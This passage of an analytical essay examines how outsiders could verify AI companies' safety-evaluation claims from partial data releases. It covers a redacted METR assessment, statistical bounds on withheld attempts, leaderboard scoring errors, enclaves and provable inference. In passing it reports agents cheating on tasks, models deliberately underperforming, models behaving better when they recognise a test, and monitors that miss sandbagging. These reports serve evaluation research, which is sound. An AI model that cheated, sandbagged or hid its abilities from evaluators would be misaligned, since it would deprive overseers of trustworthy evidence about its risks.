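In effect, Anthropic coarsened the number. A medical file that records a body-mass index of 29.9 only as "not obese" is accurate, but it hides that a slightly higher measurement would have put the person over the threshold. Anthropic's wording mattered for the same reason. Its safety policy used a doubling of the pace of progress as a threshold, so the public most needed to know how close the company was to that threshold and how sure it was of being below it.

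A rounder, more candid figure probably would not have helped a competitor, who could learn very little more from "about 2, and possibly more" than from "significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2".

In a separate review, also published on 5 November, METR examined the automated R&D section of the August report with access to the private version. It agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. The withheld material did not change the conclusion about present danger, but it did affect whether Anthropic should have considered the threshold crossed.

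### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, took up the threshold the day after the assessment came out. She had not worked on it or seen the unredacted version, so she had to argue from public documents. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the two conditions in the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026:

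- **Speed.** Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest rate it had sustained before AI was contributing much to the research.
- **Cause.** This is plausibly attributable to AI automating the research, rather than to growth in computing power or other resources.

METR's public conclusions seem to meet both. It estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before, attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and was confident that computing power did not explain it. Cotra therefore concluded that Anthropic had apparently already crossed the threshold. In documents for its share sale, the company had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

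Anthropic's more cautious wording is defensible. METR compared recent progress with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much. If that fastest rate was 10% higher than the average, an acceleration of 1.9 times would fall to about 1.7. METR also measured progress on well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to capabilities overall. If we treat the confidence interval as a rough guide to the odds, the true figure on Anthropic's index has about a 50% chance of being above 2.

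Other details support Cotra's position. The policy covers what Anthropic expects as well as what it has observed, and METR saw no clear obstacle to further acceleration. The second condition requires only that AI be a plausible explanation. A company that waits until it is certain of a doubling will realise it has crossed the threshold well after doing so.

Cotra, an outsider, was able to build a detailed argument from a few published numbers and a precisely worded threshold. Her readers can follow each step and disagree with a particular one, but they cannot do this for METR's judgement that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, which her argument on the second condition partly depends on. Anthropic could settle some of the disagreement by publishing the earlier rate it uses for comparison, which would reveal little about how it trains its models now.

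### Requests from lawmakers

A UK parliamentary committee asked for the unredacted text, and Anthropic refused in early December 2026. The committee has little practical power to compel a company based in San Francisco. The US Congress has more, and Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. He wants Congress to see the full assessment and whatever else the company and Amodei know about the acceleration.

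Anthropic's stated concern about helping other developers is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but a weaker reason to keep it from lawmakers, who could read it in confidence. Lawmakers sometimes leak, and few could interpret data on AI training without expert help. But they could appoint their own experts to read the evidence that METR found ambiguous, and learn whether experts Anthropic had not invited would reach the same conclusions.

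## Could outsiders check an AI company's result from a partial release?

A company that wants outsiders to check a safety result, but won't publish everything behind it, could release a restricted version of its records, roughly as the Framingham study did in 2009. Whether that is enough depends on the claim. Outsiders can often confirm that a success rate is below some limit even when many records are missing, but to find out how a model succeeded, they usually need the details that a company is most likely to remove.

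### Framingham's four changes, applied to evaluation data

| What Framingham did | Closest equivalent for an AI company | What outsiders could still check | What they could not check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarsened dates to the month | Replace transcripts with short summaries | Success rates, and how they vary between tasks | Whether the model earned each success, and the order of events in a run |
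| Left out about a quarter of the cases | Withhold the hazardous tasks | Results on the other tasks, and the limits these place on the overall rate | How well the model does the most dangerous work |
| Included only people who consented | Share only the conversations of users who agree | Whether a kind of misbehaviour occurs, and what it looks like | How often it occurs among all users |
| Restricted covariates such as home locations | Hide settings such as the prompt, tools and budget | Whether the scores follow from the transcripts | Whether other settings would have given a different result |

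Month-level dates made it harder to tell which of two friends changed first, and a summary can similarly hide the order of events in a transcript. Suppose a company claims its model answered honestly before it recognised that it was in a test. The transcript might show the answer at step 12 and the recognition at step 30, or the reverse. A summary that reads "answered honestly and recognised the test" would be accurate in either case.

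Summaries may also make it harder to find flaws in the test itself. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes using language models to audit benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. On one scientific benchmark, five models together found 83.3% of the known flaws from the task definitions alone. When they also had short summaries of agents' runs, they found 87.5%, though some of the models did worse. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) reports that on another benchmark, the share of flaws one model found rose from 83.3% to 91.7% when the auditing models could read the agents' full programs. The benchmarks differ in other ways too, so this is only weak evidence that full records help more than summaries.

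Withholding hazardous tasks is more likely to distort the conclusion than Framingham's removal of cases was. Framingham left people out because of consent and family relationships, whereas the AI company would leave out the tasks that bear most directly on whether its model is dangerous.

Consent is the closest parallel between the Framingham data and AI safety evaluation data. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* studied how often coding agents misbehave in ordinary use, using 8,600 real transcripts from the public dataset SWE-chat and from the paper's authors' own work. Using real conversations avoids the problem of models that behave better when they recognise a test. But people who share their coding sessions may differ from people who don't, for instance because many employers forbid sharing.

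If only 10% of users consent and a model misbehaves in 0.1% of their conversations, the rate among all users could in principle be anywhere from 0.01% to 90%. Conversations have one advantage over social network data, because a user who refuses consent removes only their own conversations and not a tie to somebody else.

Hidden evaluation settings would probably hinder outside checks more than Framingham's missing coordinates, because every AI score depends on the settings, while the main obesity regression never used home locations. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) give the example of LLaMA-65B, which scored 63.7 on a multiple-choice exam under one evaluation program and 48.8 under another. The programs differed in how they worded the prompts and extracted the answers. Neither score was published with the prompts and outputs that someone else would need to recompute it.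 *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports also omitted basic context, including what kind of access the evaluators had to the model.

### A 30% success rate with a quarter of the attempts missing

Suppose a company runs its model 2,000 times on tasks that test a dangerous ability. It reports 600 successes, or 30%, which is below the 35% danger threshold in its policy. It withholds 500 attempts because their tasks are hazardous and releases the other 1,500, of which 360 succeeded.

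An outsider can calculate worst-case bounds for the overall result without assuming anything about the withheld attempts. If all 500 withheld attempts failed, the model succeeded 360 times out of 2,000, or 18%. If all 500 succeeded, it succeeded 860 times, or 43%. The threshold lies between these figures, so outsiders can neither confirm nor refute the company's claim from the release.

Suppose the company had withheld only 250 attempts, and the 1,750 it released contained 420 successes. Counting every withheld attempt as a success would give an upper bound of 670 out of 2,000, or 33.5%, so the claim would still hold.

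In both cases the model succeeded in 24% of the released attempts, and only the amount withheld made the difference. The largest share of attempts that a company can withhold while still proving its claim is:

(threshold − released success rate) / (1 − released success rate)

Here that is (0.35 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24), or about 14%. A company could do this calculation before deciding what to withhold. It could withhold much less if its result were close to the threshold, only about 3% with a released success rate of 33%.

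Outsiders can also use the 1,500 released attempts to calculate the success rate on the 500 withheld ones. If the company's total of 600 successes is right, 240 of the withheld attempts succeeded. That is 48%, twice the rate on the released tasks. The overall rate may be below the threshold, but the model does best on the tasks that the company considers too hazardous to publish.

#### Adding a reviewer

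The company could let an independent reviewer read some of the withheld attempts. If the reviewer draws 60 of the 500 at random and finds no scoring errors, they can be 95% confident that errors affect fewer than about 5% of the withheld attempts, or 25 of them. Even if all 25 were successes that the company had scored as failures, total successes would rise only from 600 to 625, for a success rate of about 31%.

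A smaller sample would be enough to confirm that the rate is under 35%. The rate would reach 35% only if the company had scored 100 successes as failures, which is a fifth of the withheld attempts. If that many were wrong, a random sample of 14 withheld attempts would contain at least one error about 96% of the time.

These figures assume the reviewer notices every error. In planning their own study, Mohl and colleagues assumed a person would notice 80% of flaws and an AI scanner 50%. They calculated that they would need about 75 clean transcripts read by people, or about 120 read by a scanner, to rule out an error rate of 5%. If a reviewer catches 80% of errors, 60 clean attempts would limit the error rate to about 6%, and the total would still be below 32%.

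The reviewer has to choose the sample from a complete list of attempts. The calculation is not valid if the company picks the 60 attempts itself or leaves unfavorable attempts off the list.

Even a perfect check of the scores covers only these 2,000 attempts. Suppose the attempts were 20 tries at each of 100 tasks, and the model always solved the same 30 tasks. The standard error would be about 4.6 points, as in the earlier computer-security example, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 21% to 39%. The company could truthfully say that its model scored under 35% on this test, but it could not be confident that the model would do so on another test of the same kind.

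### What outsiders have found in released transcripts

Most of the public transcript releases described here come from researchers who tested AI models themselves, not from companies defending a safety claim. These releases still show how much outsiders can learn from transcripts, including several things they could not have found from scores alone.

#### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is a public ranking of AI agents that publishes the records behind its scores. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) covers 21,730 runs, whose records contain more than 2.5 billion tokens. HAL's own team searched some of the records and found that many agents had looked up the answers online instead of solving the tasks.

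Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, then found errors that the team had missed. The search took a few days, and Liu used only published files from HAL and another leaderboard, without running an agent or calling a model.

In one HAL test, agents handle airline bookings for a simulated customer. On the tasks that involve the booking database, HAL's general-purpose agent scored 13 percentage points lower than a specialised agent built for the test. But the scoring program ran only when a conversation ended in certain ways, and the general-purpose agent's conversations often ended differently. The program ran on 98% of the specialised agent's conversations but only 51% of the general-purpose agent's, and HAL stored the rest as failures. When Liu scored those remaining conversations under the same rule, the general-purpose agent's success rate rose from 30% to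 43%, and the gap disappeared.

A correction of that size would take the invented company's model well past its 35% threshold. The worst-case bounds would not have revealed this possibility, because they account for missing attempts but not for scoring errors in the released ones.

Liu also found that 68% of 2,334 airline records listed actions by the scoring program as if the agent had taken them. In 58 of the records, the agent had used no tools, yet the record showed the complete correct sequence of actions. Liu could tell the agent's actions from the scoring program's only because HAL had also released lower-level logs. In addition, HAL had double-counted the cost of many runs. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed all three errors and added warnings within five weeks, but left the archived numbers unchanged.

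Recalculating a published result from the original records is the check that nobody appears to have published for the 57% obesity figure.

Scores without transcripts are useful for other questions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) used the pass-or-fail results of 29,923 HAL runs, covering 54 models, to partly separate the effects of the model, the benchmark and the software around the model. A company could release a table of such results even if it considers its transcripts too sensitive to share.

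#### New questions about old records

Masters and colleagues reanalysed four partial releases from other research groups and found results missing from the original reports. In a release about tool safety, 20.6% of the responses that the original test had certified as safe included tool calls that the test prohibited. In a release about theorem proving, longer searches were associated with less success.

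A score can depend heavily on what counts as success. On MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning tasks, the same outputs gave a pass rate of 34.2% under one definition and 13.3% under another. Outsiders need the outputs, not just the published rate, to apply both definitions.

An audit of 50 popular software projects for training and testing AI found none that reported failed or skipped runs alongside its main score. The auditors propose that every release include a "drops manifest", a list of the records an analysis left out and the filters it applied. If privacy or licensing prevents a full release, the publisher would also list what it withheld and why. This resembles METR's redaction summary statements, but the data's owner would write it, so readers would still need an independent party to confirm that the list is complete.

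#### METR's own partial release

In October 2025 METR released 7,179 of the 10,919 transcripts in its MALT dataset, or about two-thirds (METR, 2025). The transcripts show agents working on software and research problems, and METR had labelled those in which a model cheated or deliberately underperformed. To avoid contamination, it held back every transcript from a task that was not already public. It invited researchers who needed the full dataset to contact it.

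METR could not find natural examples of deliberate underperformance, so it instructed models to underperform on purpose. It then had another model edit the reasoning in all the transcripts to remove any mention of those instructions. METR disclosed the editing and found no wrong edits in the hundred runs it checked. Without the disclosure, a researcher might have mistaken an edited transcript for a model's spontaneous reasoning.

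The dataset also shows that the details outsiders need depend on the claim they are checking. Automated monitors detected cheating about equally well with or without the model's reasoning, because cheating tends to leave traces in the code, but they needed the reasoning to detect deliberate underperformance. If a company published its model's actions but withheld the reasoning, outsiders could still look for cheating but would be much less likely to notice deliberate underperformance. METR adds that transcripts probably cannot reveal some kinds of deliberate underperformance at all.

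Outsiders can't use MALT to estimate how common cheating is, because METR searched for suspicious runs instead of choosing runs at random. A company's selection of interesting transcripts would have the same limitation.

#### Reading at scale

People cannot read most of these records unaided. Mohl and colleagues note that a single task can require 100 million to a billion tokens. They built AI scanners that found confirmed flaws in five widely used benchmarks, including some flaws that people reading records at random would probably have missed. But the scanners' accuracy varied greatly between benchmarks.

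The paper also describes an earlier review in which the UK's AI Security Institute found that a model had refused about 30% of its tasks. In a test of dangerous abilities, a refusal can look like an inability. If the invented company's model had refused in 600 of its 2,000 attempts, its 600 successes would have come from the other 1,400, a success rate of 43%. An attacker who got around the refusals might succeed at that higher rate.

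Automated readers can work well when the record is complete. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) tested one on published runs from PostTrainBench, whose auditors had already judged which agents cheated. The reader flagged ten of the eleven cheating runs without seeing those judgments. The record of the run it missed did not include the script that created the training data.

### What each level of access adds

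The next table applies different kinds of access to the invented company's result, assuming it withholds 500 attempts.

| What an outsider gets | What it adds |
|---|---|
| The headline figure | The company's claim of 30%, with no way to test it |
| Scores for 1,500 attempts | Proof that the overall rate is between 18% and 43%, if those scores are right |
| Transcripts of the 1,500 attempts | A check on whether the 360 successes and 1,140 failures deserved their scores |
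| A random sample of 60 withheld attempts | Good evidence that the overall rate is no higher than about 31% |
| Use of the model (AL1) | A new test of the same ability, with tasks and settings the outsider chooses |
| Some or all of the model's internal workings (AL2 and AL3) | Better evidence on whether the model can do more than its score suggests |
| A place inside the company | A chance to learn whether there were other attempts, and how the company chose its test |

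Even when evaluators only run a model, their results depend on which version they get. If they can use only the product on sale, its safeguards may hide what the model can do, and usage limits may prevent them from running enough attempts, as Charnock and colleagues point out. A version without those safeguards is more useful for testing a dangerous ability. Access to the model's probabilities for each token can also make estimates from the same number of runs more precise.

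An evaluator with the deepest access could train the model a little more and see whether its score rises from 30% to 60%. Even a complete set of old transcripts couldn't show this.

An evaluator working inside the company can question the test as well as the result. Transluce, a research organisation, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing the scope and quality of the company's internal alignment evaluations, to learn how well they capture deception, manipulation and cheating. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the rules for such visits, including those on the secure workplace, disputes and the timing of publication.

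### What no release of data can show

A complete release would show what a model did in the company's test, but not what it could have done with, for example, better instructions, more tools or more attempts. Researchers call the effort to bring out a model's best performance "elicitation".

In June 2025, AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* collected examples of how much elicitation matters. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, one score rose from 5% to 100%. Anthropic got a score of 0.21 on part of a benchmark of AI research tasks from a model that had scored 0.51 when METR tested it, though Anthropic said the two figures were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind raised a score from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by recalculating it to allow several attempts. AI Lab Watch chose these as bad examples,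 so they do not show how large the usual gap is.

Outsiders could sometimes make a correction like DeepMind's themselves if they had the score for each attempt. Suppose the invented company's 2,000 attempts were five tries at each of 400 tasks. The 600 successes could all have come from 120 tasks that the model solved every time, or the model could have solved every task at least once. The share of tasks it solved at least once in five tries could therefore be anywhere from 30% to 100%, and a table of scores by task would give the exact figure.

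The same table would not help with an error like Meta's. If the company never gave its model the right tools, all 2,000 transcripts would accurately record a badly equipped model failing. A careful reader might notice the model struggling without a tool it needed, but only a new test would show how much better it could do. Meta's model turned out not to have dangerous abilities, but Meta's tests had not been good enough to establish that.

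Outsiders also could not tell from the data whether the threshold was justified. AI Lab Watch's main complaint was that companies rarely explained why a given score meant a model was safe. The invented company might have good reasons for choosing 35% instead of 20%, but readers would need to see its argument, because the transcripts would be the same with either threshold.

### Checking without seeing the data

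Two kinds of technology could let outsiders verify parts of a result while the company keeps its records or its model secret.

#### Secure enclaves

An outsider could send a scoring program into a secure enclave that holds all 2,000 transcripts and receive only the totals. This would keep the hazardous tasks private without requiring the outsider to trust the company to run the program.

*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains how to verify which program an enclave ran. The hardware signs a certificate, called an attestation, that identifies the code. An auditor compares the certificate with a fingerprint of the published source code. If the company keeps the certificates in a public log, auditors can check later what ran on a given day.

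The certificate covers only the code, so a company could still input an incomplete set of transcripts. It could reduce this risk by publishing a fingerprint of each transcript as soon as the run finished. Anyone could then detect whether the company later changed or deleted a transcript, but not whether there was a run for which it never published a fingerprint.

Enclaves also have practical weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues note that all the parties have to be online at the same time. Miller describes a recent campaign that planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. Afterwards OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts to many providers, disconnected three providers, apparently including one that runs models only in enclaves. This is a small sample and does not show that the enclave hardware failed, but a provider's use of enclaves is clearly not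 enough evidence that data is safe with it.

#### Provable inference

Outsiders also have to trust that the model in the test is the one the company named. Provable inference uses cryptography to address this. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the basic steps. The company first publishes a commitment, which ties it to one exact model without revealing that model. With each response, the company then includes a proof that the committed model produced that response, and anyone can check the proof.

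The invented company could attach proofs to the responses in its 2,000 attempts and to those it sends customers. If both sets of proofs matched the same commitment, outsiders would know that the company had tested the model it was selling.

Anthropic and its collaborators built a prototype called FlashProve and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives its performance:

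| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the model | About 39 minutes, once per model |
| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens per second on one H100, a powerful AI chip |
| Size of a proof for a 1,024-token request | About 19 MB |
| Checking that proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 on one |
| Extra computing compared with running the model normally | About 72 times per chip, and 94 times at the heaviest load |

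This is a large improvement since February 2026, when *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* described the best methods of this type as thousands of times slower than running a model normally.

Producing proofs is now fast enough for spot checks. If each attempt used 50,000 tokens and the speed stayed the same on long runs, one chip could produce proofs for a sample of 60 attempts in under eight hours, and for all 2,000 in about ten and a half days. A single run of 100 million tokens would also take ten and a half days, so proving the longest tests would take many chips.

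FlashProve's designers used Lean, a program that checks proofs, to prove that their protocol is sound. But they do not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the software people run all match, so someone has to compare them by hand. Even a flawless FlashProve proof shows only which model produced a response. The company could still have chosen easy tasks, set a small budget or left out its worst runs.

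Methods that need less computation give up some certainty or secrecy. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) propose revealing randomly chosen parts of a computation, much as an auditor samples records. *TOPLOC* compares compact fingerprints of a model's internal activity, and in its tests it detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision. But the checker has to run the same model, which rules out most outsiders when the company keeps the model secret.

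### Where the comparison with Framingham breaks down

In one respect, AI companies' results should be easier to check than Framingham's, because outsiders can retest a model for as long as the company keeps it available. A government institute could write 500 hazardous tasks of its own and see whether the model succeeds at about 48% of them, the rate implied by the invented company's figures. Nobody can examine Framingham's residents again as they were in 1971, so outsiders have no substitute for the records that the study withheld.

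Repeating a test is expensive, however, and Masters and colleagues cite estimates that the total cost of evaluating frontier models has been rising 3- to 18-fold a year. Once the company retires the model, the company's records are the only evidence left. Framingham's critics were in that position from the beginning.

The comparison is less favourable on who controls the release. Framingham's administrators and NIH decided what to withhold and who could see the rest, and neither had much stake in whether obesity spreads between friends. An AI company redacts evidence about itself. Its reasons may be good, as they partly were when Anthropic redacted METR's November assessment, but outsiders cannot assume that the missing evidence resembles what they can see. For Framingham, it was at least reasonable to consider the case where the missing people were a random sample. For a company that needs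 to stay under a threshold, the worst-case bounds are a safer starting point until someone independent has examined the withheld evidence. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that the public is right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework".

The reasons for secrecy also differ in how long they last. A participant's medical history can embarrass or harm them or their family for decades. Many trade secrets lose their value as competitors catch up, so a company could publish settings and transcripts a year or two later even if it had good reason to withhold them at first. Instructions for making a pathogen stay dangerous for much longer, and users' conversations need the same lasting protection as medical records. A single rule for all evaluation data would be too strict for some records and too loose for others.

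A delay of a year or two would make the evidence less useful for deciding whether to release a model, because models change so fast. The question of whether obesity spreads between friends was still worth answering when Ogburn and colleagues reported their null result, more than twelve years after the obesity paper. But an AI company may replace its model within months, so a researcher who waited several months for permission to see the data might end up checking a model that nobody used any more. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each conclusion and withdraw the conclusion automatically when an assumption stops being true.

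Framingham's claim was also more precise than many claims about AI safety. The 2007 paper gave a regression, an estimate and an interval, so critics knew what they were trying to reproduce. The invented company's claim is similarly precise, with a 30% result and a 35% threshold. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that real companies seldom make standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or refute. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and when a model does well on an alignment test, they struggle to tell whether training only taught it to pass. Cotra thinks outsiders need to see the evidence itself for questions like these, because an evaluator's private judgement gives other researchers too little information to develop better standards.
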